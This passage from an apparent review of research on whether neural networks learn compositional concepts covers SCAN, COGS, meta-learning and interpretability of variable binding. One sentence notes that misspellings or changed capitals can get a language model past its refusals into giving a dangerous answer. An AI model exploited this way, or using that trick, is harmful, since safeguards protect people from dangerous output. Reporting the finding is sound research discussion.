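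Suppose a heavy, neutral, small object gets the label "heavy" with probability 0.32, "neutral" with 0.32, "small" with 0.30 and each of the other six with 0.01. (The real labels had only numbers.) Ried and colleagues measure whether the three mass labels are exhaustive by dividing the highest probability inside the set by the highest outside it, which gives 0.32/0.32 = 1. They measure whether the labels are exclusive by dividing the highest probability inside the set by the second highest inside it, which gives 0.32/0.01 = 32. They then take the logarithm of each ratio and calculate a weighted average over all objects. A set that represents a variable should score about 0 on the first measure and far above 0 on the second.

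If we replace "heavy" with "neutral" in the set of mass labels, this object still passes. But the mixed set is not exhaustive, because a heavy, positively charged object no longer leads strongly to any label in it, and it is not exclusive, because a light, neutral object leads strongly to two.

Ried and colleagues also analysed the steps from labels to predictions. If the same labels predict the outcomes of two experiments, those experiments probably depend on the same variable. They applied both methods to 20 agents:

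| What they tried to recover | True value | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| **Number of hidden variables** | 3 | 3.00 ± 0.32 |
| **Experiments for each variable** | 2 | 2.05 ± 0.30 |
| **Values of each variable, from steps between objects and labels** | 3 | 3.03 ± 0.19 |
| **Values of each variable, from steps between labels and predictions** | 3 | 2.73 ± 0.29 |
| **Distinct labels that stand for values** | 9 | 7.65 ± 0.57 |

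The agents had clearly learned the structure of their world, though not perfectly. The last row suggests that a typical agent lacked a separate label for one or two of the nine values. In one agent that Ried and colleagues examined closely, the second method found all three variables, but the first clearly showed only two.

### What did the agent gain?

The agent learned to predict correctly at least 90% of the time, but it took 5 million rounds. A simpler agent, which went directly from objects to predictions without using labels, reached about 90% in only 10,000 rounds by memorising the answers.

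The labels helped when the agent had to make a prediction it had never practised. In another test, Ried and colleagues gave the agent no feedback on one of the 162 pairings of an object with an experiment. The memorising agent could only guess. If the agent with labels had learned from hitting object 14 that the object belonged with the heavy ones, it could predict how far the object would stretch a spring. It was right 69 ± 25% of the time, on average twice what guessing would achieve, but the wide spread means that some agents did much better than others.

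This is a modest test of recombination. The agent knew the object from five other experiments and had tried the experiment on 26 other objects. It filled in one missing combination in a nearly complete grid of objects and experiments, which is much less than Evans's generality constraint demands. Ried and colleagues claim only partial compositionality. They compare the way each label applies to several objects with the limited recombination that Carruthers considers enough for concepts.

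The agent also can't combine its labels. Each walk passes through a single label, so the agent can treat an object as heavy on one walk and as small on another, but never as both at once. The six experiments don't require combining labels, since each depends on one variable. But whether an object floats depends on both its mass and its size. To predict that, the agent would need a new label for dense objects, even if it already had labels for "heavy" and "small".

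The label for heavy objects has some of the features of an abstract concept. It covers nine objects, and the agent uses it to predict the results of two different experiments. The agent has nothing comparable for mass itself. The researchers group the three mass labels in their analysis, but no step of the walk uses them as a group.

We also can't assume that a neural network would learn in the same way. Only one of the agent's clips is active at a time, and each can carry a complete meaning, which is why Ried and colleagues could read the agent's labels so easily. A neural network normally spreads information over many units.

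Ried and colleagues also chose the number of labels to fit the answer, since three variables with three values each require nine. In preliminary tests, fewer labels made it much harder for the agent to find the variables, while more labels slowed it down only slightly. A more independent learner would determine the number itself. The researchers suggest merging labels that lead to nearly the same predictions and splitting labels that are too vague.

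*Counterfactual Basis Extension and Representational Geometry* (Amornbunchornvej, 2025) offers a mathematical rule for when a learner should add a dimension to the ones it uses to describe the world. Suppose a learner records only the first number of each experience, and it meets (3, 4) and (1, 2). It misses the 4 and the 2, so its total squared error is 16 + 4 = 20. It should add a second dimension only if 20 exceeds the fixed penalty for having one. The rule explains why a single odd experience might not justify a new concept when a repeated failure would, but it is a theory, not a trained system.

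### Which hidden factors can a learner recover?

Neural networks can recover hidden variables too. Ried and colleagues compare their agent with a network that Iten and colleagues described in 2018. The network received recordings of physical systems, such as a pendulum whose swing dies down, and had to compress each recording through a narrow middle layer and then reconstruct it. Four numbers are enough to specify such a swing: its frequency, damping, starting phase and amplitude. By changing the number of units in the middle layer, Iten and colleagues could find how many numbers the network needed and recover their values from the units' activity.

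Ried and colleagues object that someone had already done part of the work by choosing to record the pendulum's position over time and collecting recordings of the same kind of system. That is true, but their own agent also had help, because its experiments came with their possible outcomes already sorted. The agent discovers that numbered objects differ in three separate ways, which Iten and colleagues' network can't do. But the agent has to memorise where each object belongs, while the network works out the values from measurements.

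Francesco Locatello and colleagues proved in 2019 that a learner can't identify the hidden factors behind its data unless it starts with assumptions about them. Suppose, for example, that a computer draws rectangles, choosing each one's height and width independently. We can also describe these rectangles by their area and their elongation (height divided by width). If the logarithms of height and width follow the same bell curve, area and elongation are statistically independent too. A network trained only on the rectangles has no evidence about which pair of factors the computer used. More examples won't help, because both descriptions fit every collection of rectangles equally well.

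Ried and colleagues' agent avoids this problem because it has experiments as well as objects. How far a spring stretches depends on an object's mass, not its charge, so a label that separates heavy objects from light ones earns more rewards than one that mixes mass with charge. If the experiments had depended on other properties, the rewards would have favored labels for those instead.

Fodor was right that a learner can't start with nothing, since something has to make it favour one way of dividing up the world over another. But the starting point can be as simple as nine blank labels and a rule for strengthening steps that lead to rewards. Neither is a concept of heaviness, but the agent acquired a label that works in some ways like that concept.

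## Do trained networks recombine what they have learned?

Ried and colleagues' agent could treat an object as heavy or as small, but it could never combine the two labels. Researchers test whether a neural network can combine labels by leaving some combinations out of its training and then testing it on those. This is like teaching Dora a new predicate with Ann as the only example, then seeing whether she can apply it to Bill and Carl.

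### A verb with only one use

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, gave much the same test to recurrent networks, which process input one word at a time and dominated machine translation before transformers. They introduced SCAN, a set of 20,910 commands in simplified English, each with one correct sequence of actions. "Walk twice" becomes WALK WALK, and "jump left" becomes LTURN JUMP (turn left, then jump).

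When Lake and Baroni trained the networks on a random 80% of the commands, the best one got 99.8% of the rest right. Even after training on only 4% of the commands, one network got about 93% right. These networks had not just memorised their training examples. But a random training set usually includes each part of a test command several times in similar contexts.

Lake and Baroni then withheld particular combinations from training. The networks saw "jump" many times, but only by itself. They saw "walk", "run" and "look" both alone and in longer commands such as "run twice". The test commands all combined "jump" with other words. The best network got 1.2% of them right.

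The same experiment with "turn left" instead of "jump" produced a very different score, 90.3%. LTURN is part of the correct output for many other commands, such as "walk left", so the networks were trained to produce it within longer sequences. JUMP appeared in training only as the complete response to "jump", so the networks had learned one response to one stimulus rather than an abstract concept.

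Their internal activity fits this explanation. Lake and Baroni compared the patterns for different commands using cosine similarity, which is 1 for patterns pointing in the same direction and about 0 for unrelated ones. The patterns for "run" and "look" had a similarity of 0.73. The closest match for "jump" was "run", at only 0.15, so the network did not represent jumping as the same sort of thing as running.

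Networks did better with more examples, getting 38.3% of the other combinations right after seeing 8 different combinations with "jump", and 88.4% after seeing 32. Even the networks that did well had strange gaps. One network could carry out "jump right and turn left twice" but not "jump right and turn left". Fodor and Pylyshyn said native speakers never have gaps of this kind.

### New words and new structures

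Kim and Linzen (2020), in *COGS*, made a test that is closer to ordinary English. The network has to turn a sentence into a logical form, a formula that lists the things and events in the sentence and how they are related. For "A hedgehog ate the cake", the formula is:

`*cake(x4); hedgehog(x1) AND eat.agent(x2, x1) AND eat.theme(x2, x4)`

Each number is the position of a word in the sentence, counting from 0, and the asterisk stands for "the". The formula means that x4 is the cake, x1 is a hedgehog, and x2 is an event in which x1 eats x4.

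In the training sentences, "hedgehog" appears only as a subject. In the test, it appears as an object, as in "The baby liked the hedgehog". Interpreting the word in this new role requires what Hadley calls strong systematicity, and Kim and Linzen note that children as young as 20 months can do it.

Researchers trained transformers and recurrent networks on about 24,000 examples. On new sentences of familiar kinds, the networks got 96% to 99% right. On combinations withheld from training, their average scores ranged from 16% to 35%, depending on the design. Networks of the same design could also score quite differently just because they started from different random weights and saw the examples in a different order.

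The averages hide an important difference between two kinds of test:

| | In training | In the test |
|---|---|---|
| **New word, familiar structure** | A hedgehog ate the cake | The baby liked the hedgehog |
| **New structure: a longer subject** | Noah ate the cake on the plate | The cake on the table burned |
| **New structure: deeper nesting** | Emma said that Noah knew that the cat danced | Emma said that Noah knew that Lucas saw that the cat danced |

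Tests like the first measure lexical generalisation, and tests like the other two measure structural generalisation. Kim and Linzen's networks got some of the lexical cases right and almost none of the structural ones. The gap was wider in later networks. *ReCOGS* (Wu, Manning and Potts, 2023) lists results for several, including a transformer that scored 95% on the lexical cases and 0% on all three kinds of structural case.

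A network may score well on lexical tests without much grasp of structure. *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (2022) points out that a network can pass the lexical tests in COGS by learning to fill fixed templates. It has seen many sentences of the form "The … liked the …", and only has to put "hedgehog" in the second gap. But to understand "The cake on the table burned", it has to build a kind of subject it has never seen.

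### How much of the failure came from the notation?

Wu and colleagues suspected that the formulas were making the structural tests harder than they should be. The cake is x3 in "Noah ate the cake on the plate" but x1 in "The cake on the table burned". In the training data, phrases such as "on the plate" always come late in the sentence and go with high numbers, so the network is never trained to write a formula in which such a phrase describes x1. But the numbers are only names, and calling the cake x46 instead of x1 throughout a formula wouldn't change what the formula means.

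Wu and colleagues therefore changed the training data without adding any new meanings. In a few sentences, they moved the object to the front or inserted "um", which shifted the numbers. A transformer's score on subjects like "the cake on the table" rose from 0% to 20.5%. To help with nesting, they joined short training examples into longer ones, so that the training data included high numbers and long formulas. The network then handled deeper nesting far better than any network in earlier published work.

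The transformer scored highest on these longer subjects, 82.7%, when the training data included added sentences such as "A leaf painting the spaceship froze" and used the same symbol for "painting" phrases as for "on the table" phrases. This is weaker evidence of structural generalisation, because the network had already seen subjects with a phrase attached and only had to extend this to another kind of phrase.

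Wu and colleagues also question whether the original test was fair. Many languages treat subjects and objects differently, so a learner who has heard such phrases only after objects could reasonably conclude that they aren't allowed after subjects.

The notation doesn't explain the whole failure, though. Wu and colleagues made a revised test, ReCOGS, which numbers things at random instead of by word position and accepts any consistent set of names. Transformers still got only 4.5% of the sentences with longer subjects right, and recurrent networks 13.4%, though both were nearly perfect on familiar kinds of sentence. The original numbering had sometimes helped the networks too, because they could copy a word's position instead of keeping track of which thing was which.

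### Practice with invented languages

Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, tried to train a network in the skill of recombination itself. They claimed that their method met Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge. It works like this:

1. A program invents a small language with seven made-up words. Four of them stand for coloured discs, and three stand for rules that rearrange or repeat the discs.
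2. The program writes up to 14 study examples in this language, each a phrase with the correct row of discs, and up to 10 queries, which are phrases without their discs.
3. A transformer receives one query and all the study examples as a single input.
4. The transformer produces a row of discs, and training adjusts its weights to make the correct row more likely.
5. The program moves on to another language, in which the same words may stand for different colours and rules. It does this for 100,000 languages.
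6. In the final test, the transformer receives study examples and queries from a new language, and its weights no longer change.

"Dax" may mean red in one language and blue in the next, so the network can't store its meaning in the weights and has to get it from the study examples each time. Training can only teach the network how to work out what words mean and how to combine them.

Lake and Baroni gave the same test language to the network and to 25 people. In one version of it, "dax" is red, "wif" is green and "lug" is blue, and there are three rules:

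| Word | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **fep** | Thrice: repeat the colour before it three times | dax fep = red red red |
| **blicket** | Surround: put the colour before it on both sides of the colour after it | wif blicket dax = green red green |
| **kiki** | After: give the discs for what follows it, then the discs for what precedes it | dax kiki lug = blue red |

A fourth colour word, "zup", appears in the study examples only by itself, like "jump" in SCAN. Suppose it means yellow and the query is "zup blicket lug kiki dax fep". "Kiki" applies to everything on either side of it, so we work out the two sides first. "Zup blicket lug" gives yellow blue yellow, and "dax fep" gives red red red. "Kiki" then puts the second group first, so the answer is red red red yellow blue yellow.

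People and the network had similar scores, though they made different kinds of error at different rates:

| | People | Network |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct answers** | 80.7% | 82.4% |
| **Correct when the answer was longer than any in the study examples** | 72.5% | 77.8% |
| **Errors that gave one disc for each word** | 24.4% | 56.3% |
| **Errors with "kiki" that kept the discs in the order of the words** | 23.3% | 13.8% |

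The close match in the first row is partly a result of the training, because Lake and Baroni added human-like mistakes to the network's training answers at about the rate people made them. The network's scores in the table also come from answers drawn at random according to the probabilities it gave them. When Lake and Baroni took its most probable answer each time, it got all ten queries right. That is better evidence that it could combine the rules, though ten queries is a small sample.

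They also adapted the method to SCAN and COGS, by repeatedly swapping the meanings of words during training. The table gives the percentage of test items that each network got wrong:

| Test | Ordinary transformer | Transformer with the new training |
|---|---|---|
| **SCAN: combinations with "jump"** | 99.27% | 0.22% |
| **COGS: lexical cases** | 6.08% | 0.87% |

Millière and Buckner write that standard transformers are nearly perfect at lexical generalisation. The standard transformer came close to that on COGS, but it failed almost completely on "jump". The new training fixed this, which suggests that the transformer's design did not cause the failure. Nothing in ordinary training had required the network to treat "jump" as a word it could substitute for "walk".

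The new training did not improve structural generalisation. The network got every item wrong in the three structural cases of COGS and in the part of SCAN that requires longer sequences of actions than it saw in training. Lake and Baroni conclude that the method works when the new task resembles the tasks the network has practised. Enough practice with new words prepares the network for other new words, but not for new sentence structures.

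### How far does the skill reach?

Goodale and Mascarenhas tested the limits of Lake and Baroni's network, using the version that Lake and Baroni had trained only on correct answers and had described as perfectly systematic. They kept the three rules and the study examples, made up 100 random queries, and tried each one with every possible pairing of words and colours.

It shouldn't matter whether "dax" means red or green. The network got 51 of the 100 queries right under every pairing of words with meanings, 24 under only some, and 25 under none.

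Goodale and Mascarenhas looked closely at one query, which in the words used above is "dax blicket zup kiki zup fep". The correct answer is yellow yellow yellow red yellow red. The network got it right in 46% of the pairings, or 64% when they shuffled the order of the study examples. The figures rise to 70% and 86% if we also accept answers that treat "blicket" as putting red on both sides of everything that follows it. But the study examples only show "blicket" between two single colour words, so there was no good reason to read it that way.

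With the study examples in their original order, the network got this query right in 62% of the pairings when the new word meant green, but only 16% when it meant yellow.

Goodale and Mascarenhas contrast this query with one the network had solved, "zup blicket zup kiki zup fep". They compare the network to someone who understands "Ann introduced Bill to Claire" but not "Dan introduced Claire to Anne". The comparison is a little misleading, because the answer to the solved query is six yellow discs, which a network could produce without keeping track of which word went where. We therefore can't assume that the network fully understood that query and then failed on a simple variation. The effect of colour is harder to explain away.

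Goodale and Mascarenhas also changed "thrice" to other numbers of repetitions. In Lake and Baroni's training languages, every rule produced between two and eight discs. The network could learn new rules that repeated a colour within this range, though it did worse as the number rose. It couldn't learn to repeat a colour nine times, or to give it just once. When they trained another network on languages without any rules that produced four discs, it couldn't reliably learn to repeat a colour four times, even though it had practised with both shorter and longer outputs. Someone who had the concept of repeating a thing a given number of times wouldn't need practice with outputs of length four to do this.

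Woydt and colleagues looked at the 200 languages that Lake and Baroni had set aside to check the network during its development. If we ignore which words stand for which rules, 179 of them use a set of rules that had already appeared together in training. A network could therefore do well on these 179 by recognising a familiar set of rules and working out which word goes with which rule, which is easier than combining rules in a new way.

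Even in these 200 languages, the network's three lowest scores were 41%, 52% and 54%. In the language where it did worst, one word meant "twice" and another "thrice". The only study example with "twice" also contained "thrice", and showed that a colour followed by both words gives six discs. Other examples showed that "thrice" gives three, so "twice" must double them. The network tended to treat "twice" as another word for "thrice", which would give nine discs in the study example instead of six.

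Woydt and colleagues blame this on the network answering in one go, with no chance to work out a rule, check it against the examples and correct it. A different kind of training might therefore help. *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks* (2026) repeated the exercise with five trained networks and 200 languages, and attributes such networks' limits to recombining parts without really composing them.

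### Are people any more systematic?

People got almost a fifth of Lake and Baroni's queries wrong. In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) reply to the critics that human thinking isn't perfectly systematic either. For example, both people and language models are worse at judging whether an argument is valid when its conclusion conflicts with what they know about the world. A network that makes some of the same mistakes as people may be a better model of how they think than a symbolic system that makes none.

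Lake and Baroni found further evidence that people rely on habits as well as rules. They asked 29 other people to guess the meanings of phrases such as "fep fep" and "fep wif" without any study examples. Seventeen of them used one disc for each word, kept the discs in the order of the words and gave every phrase a different meaning. These habits help in some languages but lead to mistakes in a language with a rule like the one for "kiki".

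Defenders of systematicity can answer that people's mistakes come from lapses of memory or attention, which affect their performance but not their competence. Goodale and Mascarenhas argue that Lake and Baroni can't defend their network this way, because the version that failed was trained only on correct answers and was supposed to represent competence.

We would have reason to call a network's mistake a slip if we could say what interfered. If the network answered better with more time or shorter inputs, that would be evidence of interference. But it is hard to see what could interfere when the new word means yellow but not when it means green. Woydt and colleagues make a related distinction between errors that follow consistently from a wrong assumption and errors that follow no rule. Giving one disc for every word is an error of the first kind, while failing only with certain colours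 looks more like the second.

However, nobody has shown that people would do better on the new queries. Goodale and Mascarenhas strongly suspect that they would, but didn't test any people. They are surely right about repeating a colour four times, but they may be wrong about some of the long queries, since people failed more than a quarter of the time when Lake and Baroni's queries required longer answers than those people had seen.

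To have abstract compositional concepts, Lake and Baroni's network must apply its rules regardless of irrelevant details such as colour, but it doesn't need to make human mistakes. Its words recombine with several others, which is about all Carruthers requires. But the network falls well short of Evans's constraint, because whether it can handle a combination sometimes depends on which colour is involved.

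### What about large language models?

Researchers can withhold combinations from a small network because they choose its training data, but they cannot do this with a language model that has already trained on trillions of words. Millière and Buckner point out that when such a model handles a complicated sentence, its training data may have included a very similar one.

One way round this is to use made-up words. Lake and Baroni tested GPT-4 on their colour language, and it scored 58%, compared with 80.7% for people. But GPT-4 came out in 2023, so this result is weak evidence about current models.

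Another way to test for recombination is to look for combinations that are unlikely to be in the training data. Griffiths and colleagues give the example of a proof, written as a Shakespearean poem, that there are infinitely many prime numbers. They also cite a study that compared sentences written by GPT-2, an early language model, with its training text. About 67% of GPT-2's sentences had a grammatical structure that appeared in no training sentence, so even an early model did more than fill in familiar templates, although some of the new structures could have been mistakes.

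A language model can do this even though small transformers fail on "jump twice". Russin and colleagues suggest that this is because learning to predict text is itself a kind of practice in learning, like Lake and Baroni's. A web page that introduces a technical term and then uses it in several sentences resembles a small language with its study examples. A model that can work out the term's meaning will predict the rest of the page better.

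Griffiths and colleagues conclude that the gap between networks and people is smaller than ever but still exists. They note that a misspelling or a change in capital letters can lead a language model to give a dangerous answer it would otherwise refuse to give. Such changes don't affect what a request means, so this failure resembles the trouble Lake and Baroni's network had with colours.

Vasileva's *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (August 2026) reports a test of 15 language models. Each model had to write a short text that followed between one and twelve instructions, such as avoiding a certain letter, using exactly three paragraphs or including certain words. A program checked the results. The best model, GPT-5.5, followed all its instructions less than half the time once there were seven. Claude 4.7 Opus fell below half at six instructions, and 12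 of the 15 models did so at three or fewer.

Vasileva found little sign that particular instructions interfere with each other, so these results may not show that language models can't combine instructions. Failures on different instructions were nearly independent. If a model follows each instruction 90% of the time, for example, it will follow all seven only about 48% of the time (0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48). Each added instruction did, however, make models slightly worse at following the others.

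The test also uses familiar instructions, and Vasileva didn't withhold any combinations from the models' training. It therefore measures how reliably a model can do several things at once rather than whether it can understand a new combination. Companies have since released stronger models, so the exact numbers will be out of date.

### What can we learn from a pass or a failure?

If a network has seen "jump" only on its own and correctly carries out "jump twice", it can't have memorised the answer. It must have used something it learned from other commands. But this success doesn't show how far the ability extends. Lake and Baroni's training method almost eliminated errors with "jump", but the network still couldn't produce a longer sequence than it had practised.

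A failure can also have several explanations. The network may be unable to recombine the parts, it may have generalized from its training in a reasonable but unintended way, or it may interpret the sentence correctly but get the format of the answer wrong.

The most useful check is to change something in the test that doesn't affect the meaning. Scores went up when Wu and colleagues did this to the formulas in COGS, so the original test had underestimated the networks. When Goodale and Mascarenhas changed which words stood for which colours, some of the correct answers from Lake and Baroni's network became wrong, so the original ten queries had overestimated it. A network that uses the same concept every time should answer correctly in every version. Even if it does, there could be more than one way to produce those answers, and researchers would have to examine its internal activity to find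 out which one it uses.

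## What happens inside a network when it recombines?

A system can pass a careful test for a concept without having it. Vegner and colleagues give an example from research on animals. An animal sees two red shapes and has to choose the pair that goes with them, either two blue shapes or a red one and a blue one. An animal that correctly chooses the blue pair may still lack a concept of sameness. Mike Young and colleagues found that some animals were responding only to how mixed each set of items was, without comparing the items.

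Vegner and colleagues therefore distinguish two kinds of systematicity. A network is behaviourally systematic if it handles rearrangements of what it has learned. It is representationally systematic if it also represents those rearrangements with the same internal parts, which is what Fodor and Pylyshyn thought minds do. The calculator that looks up every sum in a table is only behaviourally systematic. A network can also represent the right parts but fail to recombine them. Kobayashi and colleagues trained a transformer on a task that required recombining a few hidden variables. They could read the variables' values from its activity, but the network didn't use them on out-of-distribution cases and got those cases wrong.

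### Reading activity and changing it

The simplest way to look inside a network is to use a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to predict some feature from the network's activity. Millière and Buckner use the example of grammatical number. In "The keys to the cabinet are", the verb has to agree with "keys", although "cabinet" is closer. If a probe can predict from the network's activity whether the subject is singular or plural, the activity contains that information. But the information may have no effect on which verb form the network produces.

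To find out, researchers have to change the activity. When they erased information about number from a language model's activity, the model became worse at making verbs agree, so it had been using that information. Erasing has a drawback, though, because almost any damage can make a network worse. An interchange intervention gives a clearer result:

1. Run the network on one prompt.
2. Run it on a second prompt that differs from the first in one chosen way, and record its activity.
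3. Run the first prompt again, but at one place in the network substitute the activity recorded there during the second run.
4. Check whether the network now gives the answer that the hypothesis predicts.

Random damage would rarely produce one particular new answer again and again.

### How does a network keep Alice and Bob apart?

When a language model reads "Alice friendly Bob tall" and has to say what Bob is, it needs to represent which quality goes with which person. *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) found that models do this with vectors called binding identifiers. The model adds one vector to its representations of Alice and "friendly", and another to its representations of Bob and "tall". To answer the question, it finds the quality whose binding identifier matches Bob's.

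In a made-up example with three units, the third unit carries the tag:

| Word | Vector for the word | Tag | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alice** | (5, 2, 0) | (0, 0, 1) | (5, 2, 1) |
| **friendly** | (4, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 1) | (4, 1, 1) |
| **Bob** | (2, 6, 0) | (0, 0, 2) | (2, 6, 2) |
| **tall** | (1, 3, 0) | (0, 0, 2) | (1, 3, 2) |

If we add 1 to the third number for "friendly" and subtract 1 from the third number for "tall", the two qualities swap tags, and the model should answer that Bob is friendly.

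In a real model, the tags are spread over many units and mixed with everything else about the word. Feng and Steinhardt worked mainly with a version of LLaMA, and told it that two people lived in the capitals of different countries, such as Alice in France's and Bob in Thailand's. They compared the activity for the second country with the activity for the first in 500 samples with different countries. On average the differences between countries cancelled out, leaving the difference between the tags. They then used this difference to swap tags, and measured how often the model still answered according to the original sentences:

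| Change to the model's activity | Questions about the first person | Questions about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 99% | 100% |
| **Swap the countries' tags** | 0% | 3% |
| **Swap the people's tags** | 0% | 1% |
| **Swap both** | 97% | 99% |
| **Add random vectors of the same size** | 97–98% | 100% |

The fourth row is the best evidence because the two swaps together restored the right answers. If each swap had merely damaged the model, two should have done more harm than one.

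The tags are also fairly general. Feng and Steinhardt replaced the model's own tags with tags from other tasks, in a version with three people where guessing would be right a third of the time. The model was right 88% of the time with tags from the original task, 80% with tags from a task about fruit, 71% with tags from one about coloured shapes, and only 47% with tags from short biographies. Feng and Steinhardt also found one question-answering task in which the model bound things together by a different method.

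In the earlier example, adding the patterns for Ann and Bill lost the information about who loved whom. A transformer avoids that problem because it keeps a separate vector for each word and adds a tag to each one, so it doesn't need Smolensky's multiplication. But the tags do less than his roles. If Ann and Bill had matching tags, the model could tell that they belonged to the same fact, but it would need something more to tell which of them was the lover. Vegner and colleagues point out that these experiments don't test systematicity, because they use facts like "Alice lives in France", in which the subject and object can't change places.

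### From words to roles and back

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for representations of roles in language models. They gave the models two examples of a pattern and the start of a third. With ordinary words, a prompt for an ABA pattern might be "pen cup pen, fox jar fox, oak tin", and the next word should be "oak". In an ABB pattern, such as "pen cup cup", the third word repeats the second. Yang and colleagues chose words and fragments at random from the model's vocabulary, so associations between particular words couldn't help. Meta's openly available Llama-3.1 70B got 95% of these problems right.

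They traced its answers to three groups of attention heads. An attention head compares a "query" vector from one position in the text with "key" vectors from other positions, and where the two match well, it brings in a "value" vector. In the example above, the three groups work like this:

1. In early layers, symbol abstraction heads compare the third word of each example with the words before it. At the second "pen", they find a match with the first word. The value they bring in mostly carries the position of the match and very little about pens. The model has now marked this word as having role A, the role of the first word.
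2. In middle layers, symbolic induction heads work at the end of the prompt, where the model has to produce the next word. They take in the roles of the last words in both examples, and from these the model predicts that the next word will have role A too.
3. In late layers, retrieval heads use the predicted role to find the word that fills it in the unfinished example, "oak", and bring that word into the output.

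The test of the early heads uses two prompts with the same answer:

| Prompt | Pattern | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| pen cup pen, fox jar fox, oak tin | ABA | oak |
| cup pen pen, jar fox fox, tin oak | ABB | oak |

The third word of each example is the same in both prompts, but its role is different. Suppose we run the model on the first prompt, but replace its activity at the second "pen" and the second "fox" with the activity from the second prompt. If this activity represents only the words, the answer shouldn't change. If it represents their roles, the model should now treat the pattern as ABB and answer "tin". Neither prompt has "tin" as its answer, so the swap can't succeed by carrying over the answer.

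Yang and colleagues found the predicted effect at these positions in early layers and at the end of the prompt in middle layers. They measured how much each swap raised the model's score for the predicted word relative to the original answer. This test is less demanding than requiring the answer to change. If "oak" had led "tin" by five points and a swap cut its lead to two, the swap would count as having an effect although the model would still answer "oak". Removing heads had a larger effect. When Yang and colleagues removed the most important heads of any one group, the probability of the right answer soon fell to zero. When they removed unimportant heads instead, it fell to zero only after they had removed almost all of the model's heads.

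They repeated the search in 12 other models. With ten examples instead of two, every model from the Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 families was nearly perfect at the task and had the three groups of heads in the same order. The four versions of GPT-2, an older model, did poorly and showed no robust sign of symbol abstraction heads.

Before symbolic induction heads were found, researchers already knew of ordinary induction heads, which look for an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy whatever came next. A head's score on this kind of copying was barely correlated with its score as a symbolic induction head (0.11), so the model doesn't seem to find the pattern of roles by ordinary copying.

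Wessel's *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* reports the same three stages in three model families and shows that they already work when a model has seen too few examples to answer well. With one example, accuracy was 17%, but it rose to 88% when Wessel substituted activity from a run with a different number of examples. The model could already follow the rule, and the extra examples mainly made it clearer which rule to follow.

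### How a network learns to bind

Nobody controlled the training data of these language models, so we can't learn from them how such mechanisms develop. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a small transformer from scratch and examined it during training. It learned to find the value of a letter in a 17-line program. Sixteen lines each give a letter a value, either a digit or another letter, and the last line names the letter to evaluate. If the program contains b = 8, q = b and z = q, the value of z is 8. A chain like this could have up to four steps, and other chains in the same program served as distractions.

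The network learned in three phases. At first it learned only that the answer was a digit, and got about 12% right. Then its accuracy jumped to 56%, mostly because the network gave the digit from the first or second line, where long chains tended to begin. Much later, accuracy jumped again and eventually passed 99.9%.

Wu and colleagues used interchange interventions to see what had changed. They ran a program a second time with a different starting digit, say b = 3, and substituted activity from that run at one point in the chain. By the end of training, the digit moves along the chain from layer to layer, from "b = 8" to the b in "q = b", and then to the q in "z = q". The same attention head moves it over two different steps, so the network does not have a separate mechanism for each. The network also represents digits and letters in separate parts of its activity. Swapping only the digit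 part produced the intended answer 92% of the time, and swapping only the letter part did so 87% of the time.

This looks like variable binding that works for any filler. A network learned just as well when Wu and colleagues left a tenth of the letter-digit pairings out of training. The original network could also follow chains of up to 13 steps, although its training included none longer than four. All six networks trained from different random starting weights went through the same three phases. Chalmers said connectionists lacked evidence that development reliably produces the right kind of network, and this result provides a little of it.

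The finished network still used its early shortcut. When the answer was on the first line, the first layers moved the digit straight to the end of the program, without passing it along the chain. The shortcut depended on programs being about the usual length, so when the researchers made them much shorter or longer, the network often failed on answers from the first line, though it did well on answers from later lines. Wu and colleagues could also trace the signal only partway along four-step chains, the longest in training, so their explanation of how the network solved those is less complete.

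Wu and colleagues used a probe to try to read every letter's value from the network's activity at the end of each line. At best, it was right for 31% of the assigned letters. That result alone would have given the wrong impression of the network, which was tracking the chain it needed without keeping the full list of letters and values that a conventional computer would keep.

### What makes training produce roles?

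In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) ask whether role representations come from the transformer's design or from its training data. They trained networks from scratch on a simpler version of the ABA and ABB task, with one complete example and one unfinished one.

They measured these representations with a "role vector". At the third word of the example, they averaged the network's activity over 1,000 ABA prompts and over 1,000 ABB prompts made from the same words. The difference between the averages should contain the role and nothing about particular words. In a new ABA prompt, they added this difference at the same position in every layer, leaving the words unchanged. The flip rate is the percentage of prompts for which the network then gave exactly the answer that the other rule requires. Training data with more variety produced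 much higher flip rates:

| What they varied | Less varied training | More varied training |
|---|---|---|
| **Number of training examples** | 200 examples: about 0% | 100,000 or more: 100% |
| **Words that always filled the same role** | All of them: about 0% | None of them: 98% |
| **Number of different words** | 50 words: 0% | 500 or more: close to 100% |
| **Number of rules, with 100 words** | Two rules: 5% | Ten rules: 95% |

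The least surprising result is in the first row, where networks trained on few examples memorised them and failed on new ones. In the second row, every word always filled the same role in training, and the networks still did almost perfectly on new prompts of the same kind. They could get the answers by learning which words were A words and which were B words. When Li and Webb reversed the words' roles, the networks with a vocabulary of 100 words failed. The failures with "jump" in SCAN had a similar cause.

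With a larger vocabulary, though, networks handled the reversed roles well even when every word had filled only one role in training. They could use words in new roles, as Hadley's strong systematicity requires. A larger vocabulary makes it harder to learn each word's role separately, which may be why these networks learned the rule instead.

The comparison between two rules and ten changed the length of the patterns as well as the number of rules. The two rules were ABA and ABB, but the ten were patterns of five words, such as ABABA and ABCCC. Li and Webb also took these measurements when a network first became accurate. When they trained networks with small vocabularies for much longer, the flip rate rose sharply there too. With a vocabulary of 50 words, a tiny transformer with two layers had a flip rate of 96% when it first became accurate, compared with 0% for the standard one. Li and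 Webb suggest that the tiny network lacked the capacity for the statistical shortcut. Varied data therefore make roles appear sooner, but other factors can too.

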